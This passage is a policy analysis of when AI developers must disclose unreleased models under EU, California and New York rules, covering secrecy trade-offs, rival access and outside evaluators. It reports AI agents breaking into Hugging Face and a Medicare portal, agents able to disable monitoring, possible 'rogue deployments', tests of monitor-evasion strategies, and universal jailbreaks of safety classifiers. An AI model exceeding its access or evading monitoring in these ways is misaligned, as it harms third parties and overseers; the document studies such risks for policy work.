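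Another weakness in Apollo Research's argument is its heavy reliance on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Pistillo makes this point himself in rejecting a broad reading of a different recital that would widen the exemption for research. A critic could say the same of Recital 97, because the Act's articles define placing on the market in terms of supply in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo would presumably answer that he uses the recital to explain an unclear phrase, which EU case law allows.

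Pistillo also argues that, under the contrary reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised systems but not of its most capable general-purpose models. He acknowledges that this might be consistent with the Act's lighter duties for general-purpose models.

#### The exemptions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system into service or places it on the market. Both sides can accept this exemption. Apollo Research reads it as ending when internal use begins, so a model still in testing is outside the Act. But the compute notice is due during training, and a company that planned never to sell or use a model in the EU could argue that it had nothing to notify.

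Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company built it and began using it. A company could argue that a model that automates AI research is doing science and is therefore exempt. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because a general-purpose model that also writes ordinary code or drafts legal documents has more than one purpose. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which it covers once the system is in use.

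Pistillo distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research by analogy with the EU's regulation of chemicals. Under those rules, scientific research is work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production is product-oriented. By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it would be exempt, but a model that helps build the company's next product would not.

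The analogy is suggestive, but a tonne of chemicals has no obvious equivalent in AI research. The preamble to EU data-protection law also takes a broader view of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might adopt a wider definition that includes very large-scale research.

The exemption also refers to "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo thinks this leaves open whether a company could build a special research system around a general-purpose model and claim that the system is exempt, even if the model itself is not.

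#### Where the staff are

Even on Apollo Research's reading, the Act covers internal use only if the system is for use in the EU, its users are located there, or its output is used there. A company could stay outside the Act by limiting a new model to staff in California and keeping the model's output out of its European offices. This would be easy for a small trial but difficult once the model was writing code for the whole company.

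Anthropic's staff use its Model 2 heavily, but the company doesn't intend to release it. If any of that use takes place in the EU, Apollo Research's reading would probably require a report to the AI Office, because the model has several purposes. The contrary reading would not require one.

Apollo Research calls the question open. The European Commission's guidelines on what "placing on the market" means are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A company that disagreed could go to court. Apollo Research has the better policy argument, because its reading would cover the models most likely to pose systemic risk, but the wording of Article 2(1) gives a developer a serious defence.

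### The three regimes compared

The table sets out the main duties that could apply to an unreleased or newly released model.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: transparency report | Access for a third party, other than mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Before or at deployment | The public | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments |
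| California: internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| New York: internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or another schedule the regulator accepts | Department of Financial Services | The same |
| EU: notification | Training compute above 10^25 operations, reached or foreseen | Two weeks | European Commission | That the model meets the threshold |
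| EU: Model Report under the Code | Placing the model on the EU market | By that date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Full account of systemic risks and safeguards |

None of these laws has a capability trigger. A company that finds a model has crossed a threshold in its own framework must follow the framework, but that finding alone doesn't require it to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI's August 2026 notice about Astra would still be voluntary under all three laws.

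### Model M under the three laws

To apply the laws to Model M, suppose its developer has more than $500 million in revenue, has staff in New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. Suppose also that pre-training used 3 × 10^26 operations and began 150 days before internal use. New York's law is in force, and some of the forty partners are in the EU.

| Duty | Model M as planned | If Model M never left the company |
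|---|---|---|
| EU notification | By day −136 | By day −136, though the developer could dispute it |
| EU Model Report, if internal use counts | Day 0, or day 21 with an interim report | The same |
| EU Model Report, if internal use doesn't count | Day 45, or day 66 with an interim report | Never |
| Internal-use summaries in California and New York | By about day 90, on a quarterly schedule | The same |
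| Transparency reports in California and New York | Day 45 | Never |

The public would first hear about Model M on day 45, when partners get access. Neither the start of internal use on day 0 nor the capability finding on day 20 would require a public statement. Three governments might learn something sooner, but the EU notice contains little information about the model, and the American summaries could arrive after the transparency report.

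The developer could delay the public report by 75 days, to day 120, if it could show that it gave the partners access mainly to evaluate the model. Launching in the United States first would also postpone the EU's Model Report, unless internal use had already triggered it. The American reports would still have to be published at the American launch, so European officials could read them then.

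## Who is told about unreleased models, and what it costs

California keeps its internal-use summaries confidential for fear of endangering public safety. Similarly, the main objection to every trigger earlier than release is that news of an unreleased model helps rivals, hostile states and thieves.

### The objection step by step

The objection has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

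1. Disclosure before release gives rivals and foreign governments information they don't already have.
2. They act on it. Rival companies work faster, copy the approach or raise money to compete, and a hostile state may try to steal the model.
3. These reactions make a catastrophe more likely, because a faster or closer race leaves less time for safety work and a thief can remove a model's safeguards.
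4. Redaction and confidentiality can't prevent this without making the disclosure useless.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the company has to disclose. Belfield notes that even the planned dates of a training run are commercially sensitive, because competitors might change their plans to launch first. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, details of how an internal model relates to public ones could reveal a new pre-training run well before release. A notice saying only that a model has reached some capability level reveals much less, although rivals would still learn that the level is within reach.

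Companies sometimes volunteer information about unreleased models. OpenAI announced o3 at least 117 days before the public could use it, and Anthropic revealed that its staff were on average four times as productive when using Mythos Preview. Companies evidently don't think news of a strong internal model always does them serious harm, though they choose which news to share.

The harm to a company from early disclosure also depends on how soon it plans to launch the model. Rivals learn about a released model at launch anyway, so earlier disclosure only gives them extra time. For Mythos Preview, disclosure on the first day of internal use would have given them 42 extra days. Anthropic doesn't intend to release its Model 2, so without disclosure rivals and the public might have learned nothing about it. Both the harm and the benefit of early disclosure are therefore greatest for models that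 never launch.

Naming the data centre that hosts a training run could attract hackers, but Belfield doubts that companies can keep the largest sites secret for long. A one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training frontier models, and satellite images can show its power supply. Publishing descriptions of safeguards is more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that adversaries or a misaligned model could use them to get past the safeguards.

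### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo used to accept much of this objection. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he once thought openness about AGI (an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) would intensify a race that someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

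In Kokotajlo's view, secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. He guesses that a new frontier ability typically exists for three to nine months before a company announces it, and he expects companies to hide AGI for longer while using it to automate their research. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Even if the system turned out to be safe, that group would have unprecedented power.

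Kokotajlo suggests that once a company's models reach a set score on certain benchmarks, it should publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, publish a safety case, as he and Ball had proposed, and let its employees criticise it openly. He doesn't want companies to publish model weights. He estimates that these policies would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining safety cases and looking for misaligned behaviour. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in these policies than in the general argument.

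In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety or security reasons, which makes it harder to believe that companies always race as hard as they can. But a company that delays training for safety could cut the delay short if it hears that a rival is ahead. The Manhattan Project comparison is suggestive, but it is a single case. A state that knows a model exists may also lack the algorithms needed to build one, and disclosures can omit those.

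Kokotajlo's point about espionage doesn't settle how disclosure would affect competition among American companies, or between them and developers of open-weight models. These competitors presumably spy on each other less effectively than a state would, so disclosure could give them much more new information. Readers who replied to his post argued that published metrics, wide access and talkative employees would show competitors which research directions work and help them attract investment. Competitors could also distill the models.

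Other replies defended Kokotajlo, arguing that people in the industry and its investors already know roughly what is happening, while outsiders can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. The more important question is whether a company with a larger lead would use it for safety. If so, helping its rivals catch up is harmful, but the harm is much smaller if the company would use the lead for faster research. Kokotajlo's critics and defenders offered opinions on this question but no measurements.

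### Whether openness speeds up a race or slows it

Disclosure could also help companies slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking companies that each choose how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. If either company's models get ahead of it, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid the risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

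The economists then suppose that each company's internal progress stays hidden for L months, until it deploys its models. Let g be the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of a company's top speed. A company that abandons pacing and secretly develops at top speed gains a lead before its rival can see it:

hidden lead = L × (1 − g)

If safety research moves at half of top speed and progress stays hidden for four months, the cheating company gains two months' worth of top-speed progress. Its rival can start racing after noticing, but the lead remains. A longer delay before the rival notices therefore makes cheating more attractive.

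When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, the companies can sustain pacing only up to some maximum lag. When the risk is lower, they can't sustain it at any lag. When it is higher, they can sustain it at every lag, because racing is a bad choice for a company even if nobody notices.

A worked example shows how wide that middle range might be. Suppose safety again moves at half of top speed and companies discount future profits by 25% a year. A year of top-speed progress multiplies a company's own profit by about 1.5 and cuts its rival's by about 18%. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever the leading model is past the safety threshold. The model's formulas then give these limits:

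| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 10.5% | About 4 months |
| 12% | About 17 months |
| 20% or more | Any |

With these numbers, a four-month lag would break a pacing arrangement only if the risk were between 10% and 10.5%. The range is wider if profits respond more strongly to a lead. The model supports the claim that openness can help, but it doesn't show that shortening the lag by a few months would often determine whether an arrangement holds. It also leaves out theft and foreign governments, and assumes that both companies know how large the risk is.

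More openness can backfire. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can stop development only once, learn of a rival's stop after a delay and can't be sure that the rival is rational. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster news at first makes an early stop less likely, because each company loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes stable again only when news travels fast enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes that any slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, along with tools for verifying it, and compares this to nuclear arms control.

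In both models the benefit comes from rivals seeing each other's progress. A confidential summary sent to a state office wouldn't provide it.

### Choosing who is told

A rule can therefore reduce the cost of disclosure by limiting who receives it, but each choice of recipient also gives something up.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Prepare, criticise and demand action | Every rival and thief gets the same information |
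| A regulator, in confidence | Ask questions, help protect the model, enforce rules | It may lack the staff or power to respond |
| Outside evaluators | Test the model and its safeguards | The company can limit what they see and publish |
| Rival developers | Judge technical claims and adjust their own plans | The company loses its advantage and may breach competition law |

#### Regulators

Confidential disclosure works best when the recipient has skilled staff. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences, without the testers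 having to order them to.

California's emergency office receives the internal-use summaries but can't enforce the law itself. If nobody there can tell a sound risk assessment from a weak one, the summaries would mainly serve as a record. After an accident, that record could help investigators establish what the company had recognised and when, but it wouldn't prevent the accident. Officials bound to secrecy would also have few people to ask for advice except the company's own staff, who have an interest in the answer.

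#### Outside evaluators

In June 2025 METR published its views on what information outsiders need to understand the risks of frontier AI. In early 2026 it collected some of that information for its first Frontier Risk Report, for which four leading developers gave it access to their best internal models. They also told it how they used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. The public learned this only because the companies had given an outsider access.

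METR had to make concessions to get that access. It says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it offered companies a "silent exit option" and challenged relatively few of their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

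A METR staff member describes the process in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, so they couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months only a small group inside METR could see all the material, and new considerations came up once the author's team could discuss it with more of their peers. Confidentiality therefore made the analysis worse and kept it from the public.

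Each new recipient is also a new target for thieves. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The risk may still be worth taking. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of test attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents.

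#### Rival developers

Rival developers have the expertise to judge a disclosure and a reason to point out recklessness. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary sharing among developers as a way to pool knowledge about specific risks. Belfield explains that privately exchanging sensitive commercial information with competitors may raise competition law concerns, but that publishing it or giving it to a government shouldn't. Companies can reduce the legal risk by sharing only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or a government process.

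#### The public

If a disclosure rule leaves out the public, journalists can't compare a company's conduct with its promises, independent researchers can't find mistakes in its reasoning, and voters can't press reluctant officials to respond. A regulator can still act on a warning without them, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

A rule can also require developers to inform different recipients at different times. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to public ones, then publish the information after a short delay. For Model M, the developer might notify a regulator on day 0, admit evaluators by day 20 and publish a short summary on day 30. Rivals would then hear about the model only 15 days before partners got access. Sending anonymous notices through a government institute would hide only a little more.

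### Giving rivals the model itself

Under a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency, a company that started using a model internally would have to let researchers at other AI companies use it too. The aim is to weaken a central motive for automating AI research, which is that a company with a better research tool can improve its models faster than its rivals.

Suppose Company A builds a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast and uses it for four months. A makes progress that would have taken six months without the model, while Company B makes four months' worth, so A gains a two-month lead. If B can use the same model, both make six months' worth and A gains no lead, even though A paid to build the model. B might even get ahead of A, because B can combine A's model with training data that it doesn't have to share. Each company would therefore have less reason to invest in automating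 research and more reason to let others do it.

Companies try to deny each other their tools. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI staff used its coding tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch. Internal model transparency would forbid such cutoffs. It would also reduce the chance of one company ending up in sole control of the strongest AI, and let rivals' safety teams test models that the public can't use.

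The proposal argues that such testing might have uncovered problems that OpenAI missed before its models attacked Hugging Face. But a duty that begins with internal use might not have covered those models, which were still being tested.

The author admits that in the short term the proposal would probably speed up AI progress overall, because companies that have fallen behind could rejoin the race. In the example above, B's progress rises by half while A's stays the same. More companies near the frontier would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown. The gain would come later, and only if companies respond by investing less in automation. They may not, because a model that codes well also earns a lot of money from customers.

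Legislators would also have to decide which companies count as rivals entitled to access. A developer might offer rivals a weakened version or charge more than they could afford. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could keep automating their research in private and the United States would lose some of its lead. The author thinks a treaty with China would be fairly easy to check, because each side would only have to confirm that the other was serving its internal models. But this requires knowing which models the other side uses internally, and the author also says the American government lacks the technical capacity to verify rules on internal deployment.

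The rule would also create a security risk, because staff at several companies would have access to each new model and more people could misuse or distill it. It would cover outside safety researchers only if legislators extended it to groups such as METR.

### Showing everyone the research

Total research transparency would make almost all frontier research public. The AI Futures Project proposes it as part of Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate AI development so that neither had to fear the other was racing ahead. According to Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher sees, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and some other sensitive information would stay protected.

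Total transparency would also remove the motive to race, because no company could keep an advantage by finding a new method first if every method became public immediately. Today, a company that fears a competitor will secretly develop a new kind of model whose reasoning people can't read might develop one itself. Under total transparency, it could see whether anyone was trying. Outsiders could also inspect companies' work to check whether they were following safety rules, so the rules wouldn't have to anticipate every evasion.

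The obvious drawback is that secret projects could use the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses very roughly that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a secure area and published only redacted reports, and 14% if they couldn't leave the area or send information out. The group says it lacks security expertise. It accepts the additional leakage from greater openness because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about secret projects.

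Total transparency could also discourage useful research, because a company that can't hide embarrassing results may avoid testing for bad behaviour. The political obstacles are larger. Planned Obsolescence presents the idea as attractive but says it would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up hugely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

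One author discusses total research transparency, under which the choice of disclosure trigger would hardly matter because outsiders could follow a model from the start of training. But the author expects a more limited system built on third-party auditing, in which governments and companies would still have to decide when auditors get access and how soon the public hears their findings.

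## How outsiders can check that an internal trigger was met

Auditors matter because the only proof that an internal event took place is usually in the company's own records. Anyone could see within hours that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a system card. But if a developer fails to report internal use or a test result, outsiders may not learn for months, if ever, that a report was due.

A calendar trigger solves part of this problem. California's Office of Emergency Services can tell when a quarterly summary is late, but not when it omits a model the office doesn't know about.

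Fines also deter less when violations are hard to find. If p is the probability that a violation comes to light and F is the fine, then:

expected fine = p × F

The probability of detection, p, is close to 1 for a missing system card. If only one in ten missing internal reports were ever discovered, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would amount to an expected fine of $100,000. Legislators would have to raise the maximum to $10 million to bring the expected fine back to $1 million, and outsiders would still never learn about the other nine reports. Better checking raises p and also gets the information to outsiders.

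To check an internal-use trigger, an outsider must establish which models the company was running, when staff first used each one for real work, and what the company knew about it at the time. The evidence is access logs, approvals and dated test results, which may have gaps. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general points to OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The same month, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record what their AI systems do as critical to security.

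### Employees

Staff are the first to know when a company starts using a model. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who knew that a quarterly summary had left out a model would qualify. An engineer who uses the model every day probably wouldn't, although she might know best when that use began. Contractors probably aren't covered either.

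A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law. The second ground is more useful for disclosure triggers because the employee only has to point to a missing report, without showing that the model is dangerous. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

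California's older whistleblower law gives the engineer some protection, since it covers employees in general when they report a suspected legal violation to a government agency. The law helps less if the company has broken only a voluntary promise. Neither provision is designed to protect leaks to the press, so any employees among the people who described unreleased models to Axios in November 2026 were taking a risk.

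Whistleblowers are also unlikely to report a delay that looks harmless, because someone who might risk their career to report a model that seems dangerous probably wouldn't do so over a notice that is three weeks late.

### Incidents that reveal internal models

Two incidents in 2026 show how long outsiders can wait for information when they depend on something going wrong. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the company learned of this only in August. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and the Associated Press give the dates for the Hugging Face incident.

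| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | June |
| First warning | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI learned of the access in August |
| OpenAI connected its agents to it | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI gave notice | Public announcement on 21 July | Told the Australian government on 10 September |
| Time from event to notice | 8 days after the attack ended | 72 to 101 days |

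OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for the culprit. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access to tell the government. It would have missed a 15-day deadline like California's if it learned of the access before 26 August, though the incident might not meet the state's definition.

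Most of the Medicare delay came before OpenAI knew anything, and a deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten that period. A capability trigger that depends on what a company "first observes" has the same weakness. Requiring companies to review logs on a schedule would do more to shorten such delays.

Incidents are also a biased sample, because a model that misbehaves only on its developer's own systems leaves no outside victim to report it. Even a public incident may reveal little about the model involved. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* still did not name it four months later.

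On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents". The reported grounds are public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, not a missed report under SB 53. Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company hasn't been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The state may get documents through the lawsuit that it couldn't get otherwise, but only long after the events.

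The independent report on the breach also shows how hard it is to reconstruct events. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt said was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

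### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Outside assessors can also check before anything goes wrong. The main example is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers). They also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

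METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR was more independent than under earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. But the companies still controlled the evidence, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

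The assessment covered each company as a whole and was not tied to any release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already set out this plan to assess companies periodically and combine the results into a picture of the industry. Such assessments can find dangers that testing one model would miss, because an agent's opportunity to do harm depends on the company's permissions and monitoring. For example, David Rein, METR's tester at Anthropic, found that changing one setting made an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored. Anthropic fixed this within a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). No system card would have revealed this flaw, because it was in the company's systems.

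METR also concluded that internal agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust. Some of the evidence came from a test of whether Anthropic's best internal models could tell which of 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring were effective. Half were, and the models did barely better than chance. Combined with the weaknesses Rein found, this gives a more useful account of risk than examining either the models or the monitoring alone.

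However, the exercise is a limited check on triggers, because each company told METR which internal model was its most capable and the public report doesn't list when staff began using each one. Internal use of Mythos Preview began eight days into the assessment window, but readers couldn't have worked that out from the report. 80,000 Hours notes that METR doesn't say whether it tested the model for the exercise. The report came out 64 days after the window closed, when Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview.

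Company-level checks therefore suit periodic reports better than triggers based on a single event. An assessor can compare a company's quarterly summary with what they find inside the company, but the assessor may arrive too late to enforce a 14-day deadline. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### A second opinion on a threshold

METR published a different kind of check on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

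This case shows that a developer and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a capability trigger has been met. The disagreement became public only 113 days after the date in question and 83 days after Anthropic's own report. If a rule had relied only on the company's finding, outsiders would have had no reason to ask whether a notice was due.

More access didn't remove the uncertainty. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. A doubling of the growth rate, which is part of one Anthropic threshold for research automation, falls near the middle of that range. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz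 quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who thought Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed.

Readers can't settle the matter for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public has to trust its judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap and make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

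An outside assessment can help people check triggers by revealing that a model exists months before a periodic report is due. The assessment covered Model 2 and two newer unreleased models, Models 3 and 4, and gave the months in which each finished training (July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4). Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July, so it couldn't have assessed the finished versions of Models 3 and 4. Anthropic's next periodic report isn't due until mid-February 2027, though a finding of significantly greater risk would start its 30-day deadline.

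### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could look at logs and talk to staff as events happened, instead of reconstructing them later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, but the timing of the breach supports the argument.

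OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors ten days after Altman's pledge. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles give the company time to fix problems before the assessors' findings are published. This delays publication of anything they find by a fixed period.

The six signatories of the White House accord of 29 September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) made a broader pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and doesn't require auditors to be based inside the companies.

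Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that negotiations over the details were difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open to compromise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the aim is to bring evaluators' understanding of the company's systems closer to the company's own.

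OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report | Needs approval to publish |
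| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Tests of models' alignment after training | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
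| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR could therefore tell the public that Anthropic had missed a reporting deadline, but it might not be able to prove it if the proof involved protected details.

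Transluce is in a weaker position. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with access to at least one internal-only model, and states that this access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can't publish results about that model, which is the kind an internal trigger is meant to cover. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but outsiders would have to rely on the committee.

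Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an engineer told Apollo that internal use had begun a month before the recorded date, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a second source to publish that. If staff who aren't on the approved list approach the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would discourage the employees most likely to report a missed trigger.

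Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be a good way to find out when people started using a model. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the partners are credible.

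By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had given one team something close to the promised access, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements that had not yet produced reports. The four assignments OpenAI has described cover how models behave and how well the company tests and monitors them, but not whether it disclosed a model on time.

A rule could require every access agreement to let the evaluator publish, without redaction, whether the company reported each internal model by its deadline and, if not, how late the report was. This would add little work and reveal almost nothing about how the company built its models. Anthropic has already let METR publish the months in which three unreleased models finished training.
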